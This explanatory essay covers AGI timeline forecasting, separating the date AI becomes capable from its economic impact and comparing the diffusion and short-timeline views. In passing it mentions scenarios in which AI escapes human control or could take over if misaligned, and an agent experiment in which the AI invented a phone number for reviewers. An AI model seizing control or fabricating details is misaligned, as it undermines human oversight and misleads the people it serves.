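# When AI can do most cognitive work, and when that changes the economy: two questions in the debate over AGI speed

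## What "AGI arrives" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than one job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about how well, how cheaply and how independently a system must work to count as AGI. They also disagree about when it will arrive, with published dates ranging from 2026 to well past 2050.

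Part of that spread is a real dispute about technology, and part arises because people are dating different events. One forecaster may mean capability arrival, the time when AI systems become able to do most cognitive work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Another may mean economy-wide impact, the time when that ability leads to large changes in output, employment and institutions. The lag is the number of years between the two. People who expect a long lag usually point to diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, professions and public bodies, which have to reorganise to use it.

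In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that computer scientists typically forecast AI capability, while economists typically forecast economic change. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

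### From a test result to the growth figures

Suppose a developer trains a system to do the work of an accountant. The first evidence of success will be that it matches or beats human experts on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because real work includes many rare, odd cases, and a system can do well on average while failing far worse than any human would in the worst case. Two groups with opposing forecasts agree on this point in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, predicts that AI will remake the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change. Both groups thought that AI might top most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028,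 and neither would be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They disagree about how wide the gap between scores and usefulness is.

Next the system has to do the job as cheaply and reliably as a person. An AI accountant that costs ten times an accountant's salary passes the test but doesn't change how accounting offices work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) apply this condition in their survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They count a capability as achieved only when an AI system can deliver it as inexpensively and as reliably as humans do today. Capability arrival falls around this stage, earlier or later depending on how cheap and reliable a system must be to count as "able" to do the work.

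Then firms have to use it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the first system with a given ability will probably exist inside the company that built it. The company may keep it there for some time for legal or strategic reasons. Once a product is public, people can adopt it very fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

Firms can start using a tool long before they reorganise around it. To reorganise around AI, an accounting firm has to decide who signs the accounts, who is liable for a mistake, and how juniors will learn the trade if they no longer do the routine work. The joint essay predicts that, before the most advanced systems exist, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build the interfaces and workflows for it. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that most of the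 economy uses and that needs many further inventions before it pays off. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity overtook steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy only in 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Sarma and colleagues put the delay between the first electrification of American factories and sector-wide productivity gains at two to four decades. They doubt that AI will face the same delay, since suppliers can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud.

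The economic statistics change only at the end. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage increase after inflation. Official and private forecasters expect American GDP to grow by about 2% a year over the medium run, a rate at which output doubles in 35 years. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use its growth as a rough measure of technical progress. If output grows by 2% and extra workers and machines account for 1.2 points of that, TFP growth is the other 0.8. Even famous technologies have small effects on these statistics. According to figures in Inference Magazine, steam added 0.2% a year to productivity for twenty years and then 0.38% a year for another twenty.

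### Which step a definition picks out

Most definitions of AGI stop at the first or second step. OpenAI's charter, as Sarma and colleagues summarise it, concerns systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. High-level machine intelligence, a term common in expert surveys, means AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The joint essay sets a higher bar for strong AGI, which it defines as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything humans can do, only faster and cheaper. This definition includes cost as well as capability, but it doesn't cover how many firms have bought such systems.

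Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its consequences. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he applied the term to AI that sets off a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* explicitly contrasts the term with AGI, which refers to capabilities rather than effects.

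But Karnofsky found his own definition loose and added a second, which a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could itself be a technology that drives one, such as a surveillance system or autonomous weapons. Or it could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016. The third way tests only capability, so a system could pass before the economy changed. Karnofsky saw that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought a system that met the second would "quite likely" meet the first, and much of the later argument about the lag is about that judgment.

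Other writers have since modified, questioned or clarified the term. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) restates Karnofsky's definition but adds that the transition happens over a much shorter time than its precedents, so a revolution spread over a century might meet Karnofsky's definition but not Stanford's. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the more basic objection that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Luke Muehlhauser, also writing for Open Philanthropy, tried to convey the intended scale by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In a footnote to *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he explained that the impact need only be more or less "locked in" by the forecast date, even if it has not happened yet, which gives forecasters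 another event to date.

Growth rates are the obvious way to make "transformative" measurable. In a draft report cited by Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Ajeya Cotra used the term for AI that makes gross world product, the output of all countries together, grow by 20–30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in under three years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call growth explosive when the world's real output in some year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare with the previous peak so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. If output fell by 40% and then rose by 35%, it would be only 81% of its original level. Such definitions describe the last step, the effect on growth, and assume that AI has already spread through the economy. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of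 Erdil and Besiroglu's paper by Epoch AI, the research institute that published it, discusses growth at ten times today's rates once advanced AI systems are "widely deployed".

You can't tell from the label which step a forecaster has in mind. In a 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed when someone will build transformative AI. One measure of capability they used was when 99% of fully remote jobs will become automatable, and their medians were 13, 4 and 40 years, respectively. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), collects newer forecasts and specifies the event each one refers to. In the table, the GDP forecasts come from a listener's notes, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, and the rest come from Ord.

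| Event | Step | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability | 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human, for any white-collar work | Capability | 2032 (the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel) |
| AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Capability plus an effect on research | 2038 (Ord) |
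| "Full automation of remote work" | Capability or use, depending on the reading | 2045 (Erdil) |
| US GDP growth above 5% a year | Statistics | 2035–2040 (Matthew Barnett), 2055–2060 (Erdil) |

Erdil gave two dates on separate occasions. The gap between them suggests a lag of ten to fifteen years, though he may have changed his mind in between.

Wording alone can also move a date by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". It is safer to read the 69-year gap as an effect of how the questions were framed than as the experts' estimate of the lag. Sarma and colleagues treat it as the lag in their summary, where they write that full automation also requires economic deployment, but in a later chapter they list it among the framing effects that make surveys unreliable.

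Some observers hold that AGI is already here. The consultancy Forrester makes that claim in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a response to the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using criteria it wrote down in August 2025. AI could meet those criteria in a year when the economy grows by 2%.

### The same date, reached two ways

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, both expect AI to transform the economy in 2049. Ada expects capability arrival in 2029 and a lag of 20 years, while Ben expects capability arrival in 2044 and a lag of 5 years.

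Ada and Ben disagree about almost everything before 2049. In 2035, Ada expects systems that can do most cognitive work to have existed for six years, with most firms still working out how to use them. Ben expects no such systems for another nine years. Ordinary GDP growth through the 2030s would fit both forecasts, so growth figures can't settle their dispute, but evidence about AI capability could. Suppose convincing evidence arrives in 2030 that AI can now do most cognitive work. Ada would move her date for economy-wide impact from 2049 to 2050. Ben would have to move his from 2049 to 2035 if he still expected a five-year lag between capability and impact.

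Suppose a third person, Cleo, agrees with Ada that capability arrives in 2029 but expects a lag of 5 years. Asked when we will have AGI, both would say 2029, and a survey would count both as having short timelines. But Cleo expects a transformed economy in 2034, fifteen years before Ada does. If growth is still 2% in 2036, at least one of Cleo's estimates is wrong, while Ada and Ben have no reason to change their minds.

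The impact date equals the capability date plus the lag, or I = C + L. Real forecasters give ranges rather than single years, so the variance of the impact date is Var(I) = Var(C) + Var(L) + 2Cov(C, L). The capability date and the lag are probably linked. Ben's short lag may follow from his late date, since by 2044 firms would have spent two decades fitting weaker systems into their work. If later arrival goes with a shorter lag, the covariance is negative and the impact date is less uncertain than if the two were independent. If each has a standard deviation of 8 years, the impact date has one of about 11 years when they are uncorrelated and 8 when their correlation is −0.5. The lag may also depend on how capable the systems are, because, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

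The lag could even be negative. Karnofsky allowed for AI that transforms the world through a few fields of science while lacking many human abilities, in which case large economic effects would come before AI could do most cognitive work. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to giving C a date of its own. In the Asterisk essay, they treat strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, which developers can reach only through feedback from real use. If they are right, some diffusion has to come before capability arrival.

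Karger and colleagues write that forecasts of AI's economic effects are unavoidably "joint forecasts" of what AI systems will be able to do and of how the technology will diffuse into the economy. In practice people combine three questions: whether AI will become able to do a large quantity of valuable work, what would then happen to growth, employment and inequality, and which policies would be best. To separate the first two, the survey team described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The team told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could delay real use. Respondents then gave a probability for each scenario and a conditional forecast of the economy, which assumed that the scenario had come true.

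Under this procedure, Ada and Ben no longer agree. Ada thinks the rapid scenario is fairly likely but expects it to add little growth for years. Ben thinks it is very unlikely but would expect a lot of growth soon afterwards if it happened. The rapid scenario is an imperfect match for AI that can do most cognitive work, because it also includes capable robots. Among the actual experts, disagreements about the economic effects of highly capable AI mattered more than disagreements about the pace of AI progress.

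The same confusion arises among people who know the subject well. In *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, a thread on the forum LessWrong from when GPT-3 was current, one contributor predicted popular AI products everywhere, slow economic growth, and people still working for pay through the 2030s. Another, who held much shorter timelines, agreed about growth. The first then wondered whether they disagreed much, and explained that by "AI timelines" they meant the period in which AI fundamentally transforms the world, "not necessarily when 'an AGI' is built somewhere". The second had been planning around a point of no return, after which efforts to influence the outcome lose most of their value, and expected it to come before any acceleration in GDP. This contributor wrote that the 2030s would look "exactly as you predict up until it's too late". After clarifying their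 terms, they still disagreed about how early that point would come.

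## The diffusion view: why capable AI may take decades to change the economy

Ada, the hypothetical forecaster who expects a 20-year lag, has real counterparts. The best known are Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet and will spread over decades, much as those did. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they told readers not to count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it, because they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

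The guide summarizes the thesis as a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find this almost tautological, and call it a very weak claim. Hardly anyone on the other side would deny it. But a chain of many steps could take three years or forty, so the claim that it takes decades needs further support. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the obstacles that slow each step and to how long earlier technologies took.

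### Four stages and what slows them

In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Developers do the first two, and the last two make up diffusion.

| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention (new methods and capabilities) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
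| Innovation (products) | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | The last stretch from demonstration to product; unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms; laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes in his summary of the essay. Safety matters most in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where mistakes can do serious harm. Someone has to show that a tool works before an institution can rely on it, and a complicated model can fail in ways that its developer's tests don't reveal. One of their examples, which also appears in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, is a sepsis prediction model from Epic,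 whose software holds patient records in many American hospitals. The model did well in Epic's own tests but missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this help explain why many high-stakes systems still use decades-old statistical methods.

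Another limit is knowledge that nobody has written down. A model trained on text can learn what the nursing manuals recommend, but not how a particular ward copes when two people call in sick. Narayanan's slides argue that AI has now learned most of what it can from the internet and must learn the rest by doing, which requires people to use it. In risky fields this makes progress circular. A developer of self-driving cars needs experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but has to make them fairly safe before it can put many of them on the road. Companies got round this by expanding a little at a time, and it took them decades. (The two authors' claim that strong AGI depends on feedback from real use rests on the same reasoning.)

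Individuals then have to learn what the tools are good for, and organisations have to change how they work. The guide treats individual learning as slow but fairly predictable. Changes that need many parties to agree are much less predictable. For example, American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm this does. No airline or airport can modernise the system alone, and better computers won't help until somebody has the authority and money to install them.

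Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI companies are coming to accept these limits. OpenAI now sends engineers to work at customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help build AI into products that advise farmers on pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that companies would not need to do this work customer by customer if a capable enough model could overcome such obstacles by itself.

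### Exams and jobs

AI can pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, but Narayanan remarks that lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the test doesn't measure the ability people want to know about. The exam is decent evidence about human candidates, because someone who can pass it can usually also read a client's letter and notice that a document is missing, but a language model that passes may not be able to do these things.

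Legal work also shows why the gap is hard to close with better tests. A tester can check the answers when the task is summarising, translating or searching documents, but lawyers may reasonably disagree about whether a brief arguing a difficult case is any good. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, makes the general point that the easier a task is to benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complex work that defines a profession.

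Limited reliability could also slow adoption. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They report that agents' average accuracy has risen quickly, while their reliability has improved much more slowly. They also cite evidence that many solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real programming problems, would not satisfy the people who maintain the software.

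In April 2026 they and fifteen colleagues argued that benchmarks can understate ability as well as overstate it, for example when an agent fails a task because a website requires proof that the user is human. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's submission process. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where the correct login details were stored and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. One of these errors required a human to step in. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and most of the rest on checking its status.

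The argument about benchmarks is partly about when AI will become capable, though its proponents usually present it as a reason to expect slow economic impact. If a model passes the bar exam but can't do a lawyer's job as reliably as a lawyer, AI that can do legal work has not arrived yet. The years until it arrives count toward the capability date rather than the lag between capability and economic change. So someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about exams and still expect a short lag once AI can do the work reliably.

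### Why AGI "is not a milestone"

When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, several commentators called it AGI, or something close. Narayanan and Kapoor responded on 1 May with *AGI is not a milestone*. Their main comparison is with the Manhattan Project. The nuclear explosion clearly showed the scientists that they had succeeded, and the bomb had immediate consequences in the war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to arrive without such a clear sign and without immediate consequences.

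They ask readers to imagine a system built like o3 but much more competent at finding information and using tools. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine, and it would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn new skills from experience without retraining, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks. If its developer announced, correctly by one of these definitions, that it had built AGI, an accounting firm would still have to find out which products work on its own clients' books and reorganise around them. The announcement wouldn't help with either, so the firm would have no reason to change its plans.

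Narayanan and Kapoor think a better definition of AGI would not help much. They regard the definition in OpenAI's charter, which tests for "economically valuable work", as a description of the world rather than of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test could settle. They think society shouldn't and won't allow this. Benchmark scores can be checked in a laboratory, but for the reasons above they don't predict what will happen outside it. Definitions that require real understanding are hard to apply because it is difficult to observe what goes on inside a model. They conclude that people could recognise a transformative system only in retrospect.

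They argue that, for governments, helping AI spread matters more than building it first. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6–12 months behind American ones in models, but thought China lagged significantly in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training. They thought export controls on chips might widen the gap in models by a few months, which would be "of little consequence" over decades of diffusion. This advice depends heavily on how long diffusion takes. Six months is 2.5% of 20 years but 10% of 5 years, so a government that expected faster diffusion could sensibly care more about the lead in models.

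The authors accept that some capability thresholds matter. In the September guide they described plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They think crossing such thresholds is necessary for large effects, but not always sufficient. They concede that AI might learn to improve itself without limit, which could bring some sudden effects even while wider diffusion stayed slow. Their reply to a critic in May 2026 exempted misuse from the argument, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A firm or government could therefore have good reason to react to a specific new ability, even if it had no reason to react to the label "AGI".

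### The factory and the electric motor

The historical evidence for a long lag begins with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. He found a precedent in the electrification of factories. Buteau, summarising the paper, says there is now a nearly identical debate about AI.

In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Early adopters of electric motors gained little because many of them replaced the engine with a large motor and left everything else in place. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners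 could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition* dates the slow phase of the transition to the 1880s through 1900, the rapid spread to 1900 through 1920, and the strong productivity gains to after 1915. It calls this a thirty-year lag, while Narayanan and Kapoor put the lag at forty years in *AI as Normal Technology*. The length of a lag depends on which events one picks as its start and end.

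In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. This average would be a poor forecast for AI. It combines rich countries with poor ones, which often waited longest. It also measures the time until a country starts using a technology, and the effect on output may come later. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones, so an average over two centuries probably overstates the delay for a technology invented now.

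Electricity also differs from AI in that it needed new buildings and equipment, which David thought explained much of the delay. An owner with a working steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it, so electrification often had to wait until old buildings and machines wore out. A law firm that adopts AI can mostly use the computers it already has.

Defenders of the diffusion view can reply that factories needed more than new wiring. Those that installed motors without changing their layout got only a fraction of the benefit. To get the full benefit, they also had to change schedules, workflow and supervision. A law firm adopting AI would have to make equivalent changes. Narayanan adds the internet as a more recent example. Most knowledge work now depends on it, but that took a few decades, and the effects on productivity were small.

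Both replies seem right but incomplete. The history of electrification is good evidence that most of the gain from AI will come from reorganisation rather than from the tool alone. It is much weaker evidence that this will take thirty or forty years, because part of the delay with electricity came from waiting for old factories to reach the end of their useful lives, and nobody knows how large that part was.

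### Trying a chatbot and relying on one

How quickly people adopted ChatGPT looks like an even more direct problem for the diffusion view, since hardly anyone seemed to need time to learn how to use it.

Narayanan answers by asking how much people use generative AI. His slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults were using it, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours, and that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours at both ends of the range, so the estimate evidently assumes that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive. On that assumption, AI would barely raise measured growth in a country where everyone had tried it but few used it for long.

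A similar gap appeared among people who already used ChatGPT. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far better than its standard models at hard questions. Yet nearly a year after their release, only under 1% of free users and 7% of paying users used them each day, according to O'Reilly. Users only had to know that the option existed and when to choose it. They didn't need new equipment or their employer's approval.

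The next development fits the diffusion view less well. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, with a switcher that chose the reasoning model automatically, and use of that model rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a success for product design, which is fair, since they had always said that products matter. But a delay that looked like slow human learning disappeared when a developer changed the software. Some of the other learning curves in the table may be similar, and a developer with better AI might be able to remove them quickly. Changing the software can't settle who signs a set of accounts, however, so delays of that sort should last longer.

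### Software as a test case

Narayanan and Kapoor still held this view in mid-2026, and by then some critics had accepted its economic claims. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed with them that AI had so far affected the labour market slowly, noting that GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He disagreed with them about AI's dangers. The economic evidence supports the diffusion view less than it appears to, since Ben, who expects AI to be able to do most cognitive work late but to change the economy soon afterwards, would also predict ordinary growth in 2026.

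Software engineering is a stronger test because AI is most advanced there, adoption has been exceptionally fast and there are few regulatory barriers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that even this profession shows no sign of mass layoffs once AI reaches some level of ability. They examined reports that suggested otherwise. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap blamed AI for about 1,000 job cuts that followed an activist investor's demand for savings. Intuit's chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with his company's 3,000 cuts. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds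 better than financial trouble.

They explain the pattern by calling knowledge work a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Someone has to decide what to build, someone has to write it, and someone has to get it working for the people who need it and answer for the result. AI makes the writing faster, but they claim that greater capability alone will not automate the other two layers.

Radiology fits this account. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urged hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to surpass them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody has explained this growth by identifying something radiologists still do better than AI, and wonders whether a job is more than a set of tasks.

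The software evidence counts against the idea that layoffs follow automatically from AI's skill at coding. But the "won't" in the title goes further than the evidence, which comes from systems that mostly write code. Strong AGI would by definition also be able to decide and deliver. Better AI may not change much if people keep those tasks because customers want a human to be accountable, but it could change a great deal if they keep them because today's AI is bad at working out what a customer needs. Layoffs are also a narrow measure of impact, since a firm could produce far more software with the same staff.

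In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% of more than 1,000 executives around the world said they had already made large cuts to their workforce "in anticipation of" AI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as further evidence that AI isn't doing the work. They may well be right, but it also means that some workers can lose their jobs because of AI before their employers have adopted it.

### How normal is "normal"?

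The view's name, "AI as normal technology", has caused trouble. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Others have objected to the substance. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, and critics find it odd to call such a world normal. When machines took over muscle work in the Industrial Revolution, people moved into jobs that needed judgement. If AI takes over judgement too, it is hard to see what jobs they would move into next.

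Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and say that by "normal" they never meant mundane or predictable. Narayanan expects most future work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping control of it. He compares this near-total redefinition of work to the Industrial Revolution. A defender could add that an executive who consults a dozen specialised systems is not necessarily relying on AGI.

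The dispute is about more than a word, because it bears on the lag. The four-stage argument relies heavily on the slowness of the people who run organisations, who have to learn what AI can do, redesign the work around it and persuade everyone else. Managers who trusted AI with their largest decisions would presumably also trust it to plan the reorganisation, and their firms could then adapt faster than firms did in the age of the electric motor. But they would first need years of good results to justify that trust. Even then, air traffic control would probably stay slow to change, because no single manager can decide to rebuild it.

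## The short-timeline view: why change may follow capability quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents accept that some hospitals and government offices will adopt AI slowly, but they think this won't matter much. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues argue this most directly in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their 2025 reply to the two Princeton authors. They expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do the research even faster. They think the resulting models would be so capable that most arguments about what AI can't do would be irrelevant.

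Their case for a short lag is therefore mostly about systems that don't exist yet. They accept that industries will hand work over gradually to anything weaker than strong AGI. They too would expect slow adoption in 2025 or 2026, so it is only weak evidence against their view.

### Inside OpenBrain and outside it

The group had already described the loop in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI first of all to speed up its own research. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. This "progress multiplier" of 1.5 includes the time experiments take, so it measures the speed of the research as a whole, not just coding. The table follows the scenario's "race" ending, in which nobody slows down.

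| Date | Inside OpenBrain | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Multiplier of 1.5 | Some people automate routine parts of their jobs |
| Late 2026 | Work continues on the next model | US stocks have risen 30% in a year; junior programmers struggle to find work |
| March 2027 | AI codes better than the best human engineer, and faster and more cheaply; multiplier of 4 | The two newest models are not on sale |
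| June–July 2027 | Multiplier of 10 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper model; hiring of new programmers nearly stops |
| August–September 2027 | AI does all the cognitive work of AI research better than any human; multiplier reaches 50 | The White House makes contingency plans |
| December 2027 | AI far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task | Senior officials can consult the newest model; everyone else gets products it has designed |
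| Mid-2028 | AI has nearly complete autonomy | OpenBrain releases the model, people start losing their jobs, and the economy begins to transform |

In the AI 2027 scenario, capability arrives before economy-wide impact. In October 2027 a newspaper publishes leaked evaluations showing that OpenBrain's best system, which the public can't use, could automate most white-collar jobs. A more capable successor goes on general release about eight months later. Outside programming, most people still have the jobs they had before. Yet AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The decisive events therefore take place in one company and a few government offices, at a time when employment figures might have shown little change.

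The separation isn't complete, since GDP is already "ballooning" by the end of 2027, before the general release. But the order is deliberate. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland puts an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 and an "industrial explosion", when AI directs the building of robots and factories, in 2028.

AI 2027 doesn't assume that more ability brings a proportional increase in output, even inside OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of its coding model, which the AI Futures Project equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. This workforce makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research slow it down. By June algorithms are improving at ten times the normal rate, but they account for only about half of AI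 progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which grows no faster than before, so overall progress is about five times as fast.

The order of events depends heavily on how quickly the loop runs. Over 2027, the scenario's AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Its writers thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, it would take about five years instead of one. Firms could adopt the weaker systems during those years, so the economy might change a great deal before anyone built a superintelligence.

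Kokotajlo's team has since written a scenario with roughly that order. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, so superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction, so these figures are not his forecast for the 2030s. Still, his team seems to expect AI to change the economy quickly even when governments deliberately hold back its most advanced forms.

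### Doctors who didn't wait for their hospitals

Much of the evidence for slow adoption comes from software that an institution has to buy, such as the sepsis model. To adopt it, a hospital's medical director attends long meetings, pays the developer millions, hires specialists to connect it to the hospital's systems and sends the doctors to training. The AI Futures Project regards this process as a relic of the 2010s, when narrow prediction tools were the only AI that seemed useful. Today a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether it misses anything, without the hospital's approval or knowledge.

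The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. A member of the group who practises medicine in the San Francisco Bay Area thought the figure for doctors was about right, though doctors there may not be typical. The group says all these numbers are "the lowest they will ever be".

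Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that such surveys count people and not hours, and that generative AI took up only a small share of American working time in 2024. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon. A White House official could have got a formula for tariffs out of a chatbot in one session, as some journalists suspected in April 2025 when the published rates resembled what four popular models recommended. (The government denied it.)

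The tariff example is good whether or not it happened, because one person's decision can affect a whole economy. Amazon is a worse example for the group's purpose. Those few minutes of shopping matter because of the warehouses, delivery routes and payment systems behind them, which took years to build.

Heavy use doesn't guarantee more output either. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The AI Futures Project jokes that this helps its case: if people take up a tool this fast when it slows them down, they will take up a useful one even faster. That seems right about adoption, but it also means that rapid adoption is weak evidence of higher productivity. The surveys show that people in cautious professions will try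 AI without waiting for permission, but hospitals and courts may still not let it make the decisions.

### Who sets the pace

In the short-timeline view, the most aggressive adopters determine how fast the economy changes, so it doesn't have to wait for the most careful ones. In July 2025, the company behind the chatbot Grok released an update that led the chatbot to call itself "MechaHitler". The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project doubts that a society that kept using Grok after this will spend decades checking AI for small inaccuracies.

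On this view, competition would push companies to adopt AI quickly. If one accounting firm can use AI to do an audit for a tenth of the usual price, its rivals have to do the same or lose their clients. Sarma and colleagues list competition, between countries as well as companies, among the main reasons to expect AI to spread quickly once it is highly capable.

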